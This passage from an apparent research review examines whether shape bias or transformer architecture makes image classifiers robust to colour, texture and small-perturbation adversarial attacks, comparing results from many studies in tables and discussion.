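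Swin-B and PVT-v2 were clearly the hardest to fool with colour. But hue and saturation shifts fooled ViT-B more often than Inception-v3 or EfficientNet-B7, and they fooled MobileViT-S about as often as ResNet-152. Shape bias doesn't explain the order either. If Kim and colleagues' figures also hold for these copies of the networks, Swin-B has less shape bias than ViT-B or Inception-v3, yet it resisted both colour attacks better.

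The results for tAdv fit the texture-bias explanation better. All three pure transformers did better than all the convolutional networks, and ViT-B's advantage over ResNet-152 was proportionally larger than under the colour attacks. But tAdv relies partly on small perturbations, which often transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers.

Changing the surrogate is one way to check for this problem. If Swin-B resists an attack only because it differs from ResNet-50, its advantage should shrink when the surrogate is another transformer. The table compares the error rates of ResNet-152 and Swin-B with each surrogate. DiffPGD-MI, which relies on a small perturbation, serves as a comparison.

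| Attack | ResNet-152, via ResNet-50 | Swin-B, via ResNet-50 | ResNet-152, via ViT-B | Swin-B, via ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | 46.5% | 20.3% | 41.4% | 19.9% |
| Natural Color Fool | 60.5% | 19.8% | 42.3% | 20.0% |
| tAdv | 30.2% | 15.2% | 22.3% | 16.3% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 78.9% | 26.5% | 41.3% | 42.1% |

With DiffPGD-MI, Swin-B's advantage of 52 percentage points disappears, so a test that used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate would have overestimated the transformer's robustness. With the two colour attacks, Swin-B's error stays near 20% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so it does seem to tolerate these recolourings better than ResNet-152. For tAdv, the gap falls from 15 points to 6, so much of the transformers' apparent resistance to texture attacks probably came from poor transfer.

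### Recolouring without a surrogate

As a control for Natural Color Fool, Yuan and colleagues ran a test without a surrogate network. They chose realistic colours at random for each region, so the images were not tuned against any classifier. The table compares the results with those of the full attack, which was computed on ResNet-18. The last two columns give the share of each network's correct answers that became wrong after recolouring, with the same correction for errors on clean images as before.

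| Network | Type | Clean error | Random realistic colours | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 11.4% | 22% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 7.5% | 18% | 64% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 7.9% | 14% | 51% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 19.2% | 10% | 36% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 13.3% | 22% | 46% |
| XCiT-N12 | Transformer | 13.7% | 13% | 48% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 5.8% | 6% | 29% |

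DeiT-S was the most robust network in both tests. ViT-S, however, lost as many correct answers to random colours as VGG-19, and more than ResNet-50. The full attack was computed on a surrogate network closely related to ResNet-50, which probably helps explain why it fooled ResNet-50 more often than ViT-S. When Yuan and colleagues computed the attack directly on each network, it fooled ViT-S on 93.9% of images and ResNet-18 on 92.9%.

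The two small transformers, ViT-S and DeiT-S, have much the same design, but the full attack made one misclassify 46% of the images it had classified correctly, and the other 29%. That difference is about as large as the one between ViT-S and ResNet-50, so changing how a transformer is trained may affect its robustness as much as replacing convolution with attention.

In the same paper, attacks transferred unevenly among transformers. Images computed on ViT-S fooled ViT-B 62.7% of the time, more often than they fooled any of the three convolutional networks tested. They fooled DeiT-S only 25.9% of the time and Swin-T, a small version of Swin, only 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack fails to exploit information from the transformers' earlier layers. A simpler explanation is that DeiT-S and Swin-T tolerate colour changes well; DeiT-S also did well when the colours were random.

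### A fairer comparison

Four differences between the networks could produce these results without any help from attention or shape bias.

Clean accuracy is the easiest to handle, but it can be very misleading. Inception-v3 misclassified 19.2% of the unaltered images in Yuan and colleagues' tests and 4.8% in Jiang and colleagues', although both groups used the standard set of 1,000 ImageNet images for testing attacks. Under random colours, its raw error was 27.3%, higher than ResNet-50's 24.2%, but the recolouring turned fewer of Inception-v3's correct answers into errors.

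Augmentation is probably the most important difference for colour attacks. Many modern training recipes use RandAugment, which jitters colours and reduces the number of colour levels. A network trained on oddly coloured dogs can learn to ignore a dog's colour, regardless of how much it relies on shape. The effect can be large, as it was for the VGG-16 that Hosseini and Poovendran trained on colour-shifted images.

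Pre-training data could matter in a similar way. Some transformers are trained on far more photographs than ImageNet contains, so their training data include each kind of object in more colours and materials. The remaining problem is that attacks transfer poorly between architectures, which made Swin-B look more robust to DiffPGD-MI than it was.

To avoid these problems, experimenters could train ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, DeiT-S and Swin-T from scratch on ImageNet, both with and without colour augmentation but otherwise using the same recipe. They would then choose versions with similar clean accuracy, keep only the images that all of them classify correctly, attack each network directly, and record how large a change each image needed before it was misclassified. They would also measure shape bias on greyscale cue-conflict images, to avoid mistaking a tolerance for odd colours for a preference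 for shape.

If attention protects a network, fooling the transformers should take larger changes in both training conditions. If colour augmentation protects it, the version of each network trained with augmentation should be harder to fool than the version trained without it. If shape bias protects it, networks with higher shape-bias scores should be more robust across both families, and this relationship should be strongest for texture attacks.

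### Images that only the network recognises

A July 2026 study tested the supposed advantage of transformers from the opposite direction. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered photographs so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while making sure that the network still gave the right answer. The altered image $x'$ must satisfy

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad F(x') = y$$

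where $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ is now a minimum size for the change instead of a maximum. At each step, the method adjusts the pixels to make the network more confident in $y$, and pushes the image away from the original if it has come too close.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 classified all these images correctly with almost complete confidence. Five people recognised 85% of the unaltered images but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones. The alterations destroyed texture faster than edges. At $\epsilon = 5$, a standard measure of texture similarity had fallen to zero, but the match between the original and altered edges was still 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

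Borji reasoned that a shape-biased network should make better use of the surviving edges. He tested this by giving altered images computed on one convolutional network to a second convolutional network and to a small vision transformer. To allow for the transformer's lower clean accuracy, he divided each network's accuracy on the altered images by its accuracy on the originals. The transformer's ratio was 0.08 to 0.11 lower than the second convolutional network's at every $\epsilon$ from 2.5 upwards, contrary to his prediction.

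The failed prediction is weaker evidence against shape bias than it looks. The transformer had only 1.8 million parameters and trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and Borji inferred its shape bias from earlier papers on other transformers instead of measuring it. The average also combines two sources of images that gave very different results. At $\epsilon = 12$, VGG-11 recognised 50% of the images computed on ResNet-18, while the transformer recognised 25%. Of the images computed on VGG-11, ResNet-18 recognised 23% and the transformer 22%.

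The surviving edges may also have been too poor to classify the images. Borji trained a classifier on edge maps alone, and it recognised 60% of the unaltered pictures but only 19% at $\epsilon = 5$ and 10.5% at $\epsilon = 16$, where guessing would give 10%. Even a network that always favoured shape over texture might therefore have failed on these images.

The second convolutional network may have done better for a reason unrelated to shape. The method makes the first network more confident in the correct class, probably by adding patterns that this network associates with the class. A similar network may have learned some of the same patterns, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain the transfer of ordinary adversarial examples. This explanation would also account for the other networks doing worst on images computed on the transformer. At $\epsilon = 16$ they kept on average 15% of their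 normal accuracy on those images, compared with 41% for images computed on ResNet-18.

These reversed examples show that a network, including a transformer, can keep its answer when the original texture and most of the visible shape are gone, so its decisions can rest on patterns other than these. That favours the fragile-feature account. But a colour or texture attack adds evidence for a wrong class, whereas Borji's method adds evidence for the right one, so his results don't show how easily misleading colour or texture would change a transformer's answer.

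Borji also tested CLIP on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, heavily altered with changes computed on ResNet-152. CLIP chose the right class 33% of the time, while VGG-16 recognised almost none of the images. CLIP had only ten classes to choose from, so guessing would have given 10%. It scored 61% when the changes were replaced with random noise of the same size, so the changes did more than remove detail.

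## Do models with more shape bias withstand attacks better in general?

Networks with more shape bias tend to resist small perturbations better, but adversarially trained networks account for most of this correlation. Among networks trained in other ways, shape bias hardly predicts how well a network resists an attack. The large comparisons used small perturbations or random corruptions, and none tested attacks on colour or texture.

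These tests are easy to confuse. Unlike an attack, a random corruption such as noise, blur or fog doesn't depend on the classifier. A small-norm attack can change an image only slightly, which rules out most visible changes of colour and texture. A network may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. When Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 networks, accuracy under a small-norm attack did not correlate with accuracy on most of their other benchmarks, which included corrupted photographs and sketches.

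### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Earlier comparisons often mixed architectures, so a correlation with shape bias could have come from other differences between the networks. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore used only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They included the original network, 15 from a series on adversarial training, 12 trained on altered images, ten trained with modern recipes, six that learned their features without labels, the three stylized networks of Geirhos and colleagues, and one whose filters stayed random.

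They measured shape bias on the original cue-conflict images and attacked each network directly with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes pixel values in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and after each step it cuts back any change that exceeds a set limit. The limit was only 0.5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, because networks without adversarial training are so easy to fool.

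The rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy under attack, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. Without the 15 networks from the adversarial training series, the correlation falls to about 0.1 or less. The table shows some of the networks. Its last column divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so that a network's ordinary mistakes don't count against it.

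| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% | 24% |
| SIN only | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% | 20% |
| Modern recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 50% |
| Noisy images | 51% | 67.2% | 48.3% | 72% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.5/255 | 37% | 73.7% | 65.1% | 88% |
| Adversarial, limit 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 92% |
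| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 52.6% | 96% |

The SIN-only network has the most shape bias of all 48 networks and the lowest accuracy under attack. Even after the correction for errors on clean images, it is slightly easier to fool than the ordinary network. The modern recipe lowered shape bias a little but doubled the share of correct answers that survived the attack.

Gavrikov and Keuper report that robustness among the adversarially trained networks peaks at a shape bias of roughly 50% and then declines, and they suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best. But the decline seems to occur because training against larger perturbations makes a network worse on unaltered photographs, and those mistakes also lower its accuracy under attack. Robustness keeps rising through the whole series if it is measured only on the photographs each network classified correctly before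 the attack. Shape bias and robustness do increase together here, but stronger adversarial training could easily raise both without one causing the other.

The same study also tested networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that fool networks. Gavrikov and Keuper found that only strongly texture-biased networks made much progress on these photographs, although some researchers blame the errors on texture bias. The best network classified 16.7% of them correctly and had a shape bias of 17%, while the SIN-only network classified 2.4% correctly. They suggest that a network may need some texture bias to overcome the misleading cues. It is also possible that modern training recipes improved recognition in general and happened to lower shape bias.

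### Coarse and fine detail

Gavrikov and Keuper also measured each network's low-frequency and high-frequency bias. Low-frequency bias is the share of a network's accuracy that remains after a low-pass filter, which keeps only the coarse variation in an image, such as large areas of light and dark. High-frequency bias is the share that remains after a high-pass filter, which keeps only the fine detail. Both are averaged over four filter strengths.

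Networks with more low-frequency bias resisted the PGD attack better. This makes sense because small-norm attacks on ImageNet networks mostly add fine detail. Low-frequency bias also correlates with shape bias (0.66), so shape bias may predict robustness partly because networks that have it also tend to rely on coarse information. The SIN-only network fits this explanation. It was easy to attack despite its shape bias of 81%, and it kept only 56% of its accuracy on coarse images, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

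If that is why some shape-biased networks resist small perturbations, there is little reason to expect them to resist recolouring. Turning a whole bus from red to blue is a coarse change, so a low-pass filter would not remove it.

The evidence on fine detail is less clear. Networks that relied more on fine detail (high-frequency bias) were less robust on average, but Gavrikov and Keuper reject the connection because networks with almost none of this bias ranged from very robust to very fragile.

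In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) offered a related explanation. They added noise of different coarseness to greyscale, low-contrast images to find which band of frequencies people and networks use to recognise objects. As Gavrikov and Keuper describe the results, people use a band about one octave wide, so its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. Networks use a much wider band, so noise that people can ignore still disrupts them. The properties of a network's band correlated strongly with its shape bias and, in adversarially trained networks, with robustness.

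However, adversarial training made the band even wider, and less like the human one. Networks with a wider band were more robust if they had been adversarially trained but less robust if they hadn't, so it is hard to treat the width as the cause. Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test with more networks and many more images. They again found a moderate link between the width of the band and adversarial robustness, though with many exceptions, and they found no link between the centre of the band and robustness. Since the test images are greyscale, the band can't show how a network would respond to a change of colour.

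### Comparisons across architectures

Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether networks with more human-like vision are harder to attack. They took 144 models, most of them convolutional, from the Brain-Score library, which scores each model on how closely it matches primate brain recordings and people's answers, and on how well it does on standard recognition tests. They compared 105 of these scores with the models' accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four small-norm attacks, at perturbation limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the scale from 0 to 255.

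A model's average similarity to human behaviour explained 6% of the variation in robustness at the smallest limit and almost none at the other two. Some individual scores were more strongly related to robustness. At the largest limit, shape bias and the share of cue-conflict images that a model assigned to the shape class were among the recognition scores with the strongest positive correlations. These correlations are probably moderate, since the chart's colour scale stops at 0.4.

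Hoak and colleagues conclude that models which classify by shape, as people do, will be more robust. A correlation isn't enough to establish this, especially as some of the 144 models had adversarial training. In the ResNet-50 comparison, such networks produced most of the correlation. Hoak and colleagues also plotted the models so that those with similar scores lie close together, and the robust ones formed a tight, separate cluster. We would expect this if most of them were adversarially trained, but the plot doesn't identify which models were. Recalculating the correlations without those networks would show whether they account for the result.

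Researchers could also use the same data for a test closer to recolouring. Brain-Score includes accuracy on images in false colours, so they could check whether models with more shape bias tolerate wrong colours better, without running new attacks. The colours would be fixed rather than chosen to fool each model, but the result would still be more relevant than one based on small perturbations.

#### Keeping both cues

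Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, compared 43 classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on images with captions. They tested only random corruptions, including lower contrast, blur and noise.

They made two versions of each photograph. For the first, they smoothed away the texture while preserving strong edges. For the second, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same photograph, which destroys the object's overall shape. If $Q_S$ is a network's accuracy on the smoothed images, $Q_T$ its accuracy on the rearranged ones and $Q_O$ its accuracy on the originals, their robustness score is

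$$R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

A network scores high only if it can recognise objects from shape alone and from texture alone. The score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with robustness to corruptions, compared with 0.79 for shape bias on cue-conflict images. For example, a CLIP model with a shape bias of 56% kept 70% of its accuracy on corrupted images, while a large ConvNeXt with a shape bias of 35% kept 78%. The ConvNeXt recognised 84% of the smoothed images and 97% of the rearranged ones, compared with 80% and 76% for CLIP.

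The 0.95 correlation is partly to be expected, because the score and the outcome both measure accuracy on degraded photographs. The correlation for shape bias may also reflect how good the models are overall, since they range from VGG-19, which did badly on both measures, to recent transformers that did well on both. Still, the result suggests that being able to use both cues helps more against corruptions than preferring shape does. This may not hold for colour and texture attacks, which put the cues in conflict, so that a model's preference matters more.

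#### One model during training

In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed one OpenCLIP model through 65 epochs of training. Its texture bias peaked early and then fell, and so did the share of accuracy it lost when they added random noise to small photographs. The two curves had a correlation of 0.62.

Many properties of a network change during training, so two of them can easily correlate without one causing the other. Sensitivity to noise correlated even more strongly (0.84) with how well the model's features matched people's ratings of image quality, but few people would conclude that matching those ratings makes a network fragile. The study also did not test any attacks.

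### Edge maps and stylized images

Stylized training might improve robustness either by making a network rely more on shape or by showing it more varied pictures. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects with edge maps, which show a photograph's contours without surface texture or varied styles.

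They trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes. Apart from the ordinary network, each was trained first on altered images and then on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so that accuracy can't explain the differences. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy under 15 kinds of random corruption.

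| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one but was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. The most robust network was trained on blended images and gave fewer shape answers than any other network with altered training. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make the network robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Taking the styles from other photographs instead of paintings worked nearly as well.

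They measure shape bias by the number of shape answers. By the usual definition, the network trained on stylized photographs has a shape bias of 94% (34 out of 36) and the edge-map network has 75% (46 out of 61), so it is debatable whether edge maps increased shape bias more than stylization did. The conclusion holds either way, because even by the usual definition, edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% without making the network more robust, and the blended images gave the best robustness with a shape bias of only 63%.

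The result applies to random corruptions and may not extend to colour attacks. Noise adds false edges and blur removes real ones, so both damage the features that edge maps teach. Recolouring leaves most edges in place, so the edge-map network might resist it better than an ordinary network does. This would be fairly easy to test.

Mummadi and colleagues also found that a network can become more shape-biased without learning new filters. They froze an ordinary network's filters and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift its features. After this retraining on stylized images, the network gave 130 shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images, up from 63. Retraining the same numbers on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred photographs from 43% to 77%. Ordinary networks seem to have many useful features already but give them little weight.

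#### The same images with different labels

Li and colleagues labelled cue-conflict images by shape, texture or both. Comparing models trained with each kind of label is another way to separate the effect of shape from that of varied pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper included three such ResNet-50s, one for each kind of label, in their PGD test.

| Labels on cue-conflict images | Shape bias | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers kept |
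|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 28% | 25.2% | 33% |
| Both | 26% | 26.0% | 34% |
| Texture | 20% | 16.8% | 22% |

The network with texture labels was slightly easier to fool than an ordinary ResNet-50, which kept 24% of its correct answers. The networks with shape labels and with both labels were clearly harder to fool. The pattern was similar for random corruptions, where those two networks got about 48% right, compared with 42% for the one with texture labels and 41% for the ordinary network.

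This is the best evidence here that learning to follow shape helps, but it seems to conflict with the edge-map experiment. The two results are consistent if the benefit comes from learning to ignore surface changes. A network trained with shape labels sees the same class with many different surfaces and must give the same answer each time. With texture labels, the surface determines the answer, so training doesn't teach the network to ignore it. Edge maps remove the surface, so a network trained on them sees outlines but no misleading textures.

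The effect is also modest, since training on conflicting cues raised shape bias only from 21% to 26–28%. The network that learned both labels did at least as well as the one that learned shape alone. It is unknown whether this ranking of the two networks would hold under colour and texture attacks.

### Animals, artefacts and kinds of damage

The benefit of shape bias depends on the object and the type of corruption. Qiu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 64 classes of animals and 64 classes of man-made objects. They made one network prefer shape by replacing about half of its training photographs with edge drawings or similar maps, and made another prefer texture by using shuffled patches instead. They tested both on 15 kinds of random corruption.

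The shape-biased network was more accurate on average, at 45.6% against 41.3%. Its advantage was largest on noise and weather effects such as frost, where it scored 46.4% against 33.9%. It did worse on images with zoom blur, at 44.2% against 50.8%. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network, so it can't show whether either kind of training improved robustness overall.

In a further experiment, networks saw only shape features or only texture features. On corrupted images of artefacts, accuracy was 34% with shape and 19% with texture, while on corrupted images of animals it was 25% with shape and 28% with texture. If something similar is true of attacks, more shape bias could help a network classify artefacts correctly but do little for animals, and an average over all classes would hide the difference.

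Qiu and colleagues ran their adversarial test on networks trained in other ways, not on these shape-biased and texture-biased networks. They used the one-step FGSM attack, another small-norm method. With changes of up to about 8/255, an ordinary network got 35.0% right and one trained with stylized images got 40.8%. A network trained on blends of two photographs, with blended labels, got 47.8%, though that training method is not designed to separate shape from texture.

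Their own method did best, at 59.3%. It has one output branch that specialises in shape, one in texture and one that uses both, and it learns how much weight to give each branch for each image. A control network whose three branches all trained on the same kinds of image reached 57.1%, so separating shape from texture added only about two percentage points.

### Adversarial training and colour

Adversarially trained networks have a high shape bias and resist small perturbations. If shape bias protected against surface changes in general, these networks should also resist recolouring.

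*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* compared AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions of the same networks. Average shape bias rose from about 25% to 67%. Tests that removed one cue also suggested a shift towards shape. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 recognised 54% of photographs reduced to pure black and white, compared with 17% for the ordinary one, and 22% of silhouettes, compared with 4%. It recognised fewer scrambled photographs, 34% compared with 58%. Kim and colleagues dispute that adversarial training improves the use of shape, based on their REFINED-BIAS test, but the rise in shape bias on cue-conflict images is large and consistent.

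But a high shape bias doesn't seem necessary for resisting small perturbations. The same paper tested two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. Both mostly followed texture, with shape biases of 32% and 37%. Yet they got 69% and 74% of images right under a PGD attack, while the network trained only on adversarial images had a shape bias of 70% and got 36% right. The figures for the mixed training are surprisingly high and may partly reflect a weakness in the attack, so they need confirmation.

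This training might not help against recolouring because it uses only small perturbations. The networks trained on changes with an L2 size of at most 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, shifts each colour value by about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. A red bus therefore stays red in every training image, and the training does not discourage the network from relying on an object's overall colour. The network might even rely on colour more, because the training makes some other cues less useful.

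The paper's findings about the networks' internal features are partly consistent with this. After adversarial training, more of the hidden units detected simple features such as textures and colours, and fewer detected whole objects. But the edge detectors in AlexNet's first layer often changed from colourful to black and white, so colour didn't become more prominent everywhere.

Tests of the colour attacks themselves provide clearer evidence. In those by Hosseini and Poovendran and by Bhattad and colleagues, networks trained against small perturbations resisted recolouring hardly better than ordinary networks. Neither study measured the shape bias of the networks it attacked, but adversarial training has raised shape bias in every architecture in the comparison above.

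A network that follows shape on cue-conflict images has ignored some misleading colours, but it can still be fooled by a change of colour. The colours in the test are fixed, while an attacker can try hundreds of recolourings of the same photograph and needs only one that works.

Shape bias also leaves out answers that match neither cue. The six networks in the adversarial training comparison gave such answers on 27% to 44% of the cue-conflict images. Suppose a network has a shape bias of 70% but names one of the two classes on only 60% of the images. It gives the shape class on 42% of all the images. An attacker who wanted any wrong answer would count the other 58% as successes.
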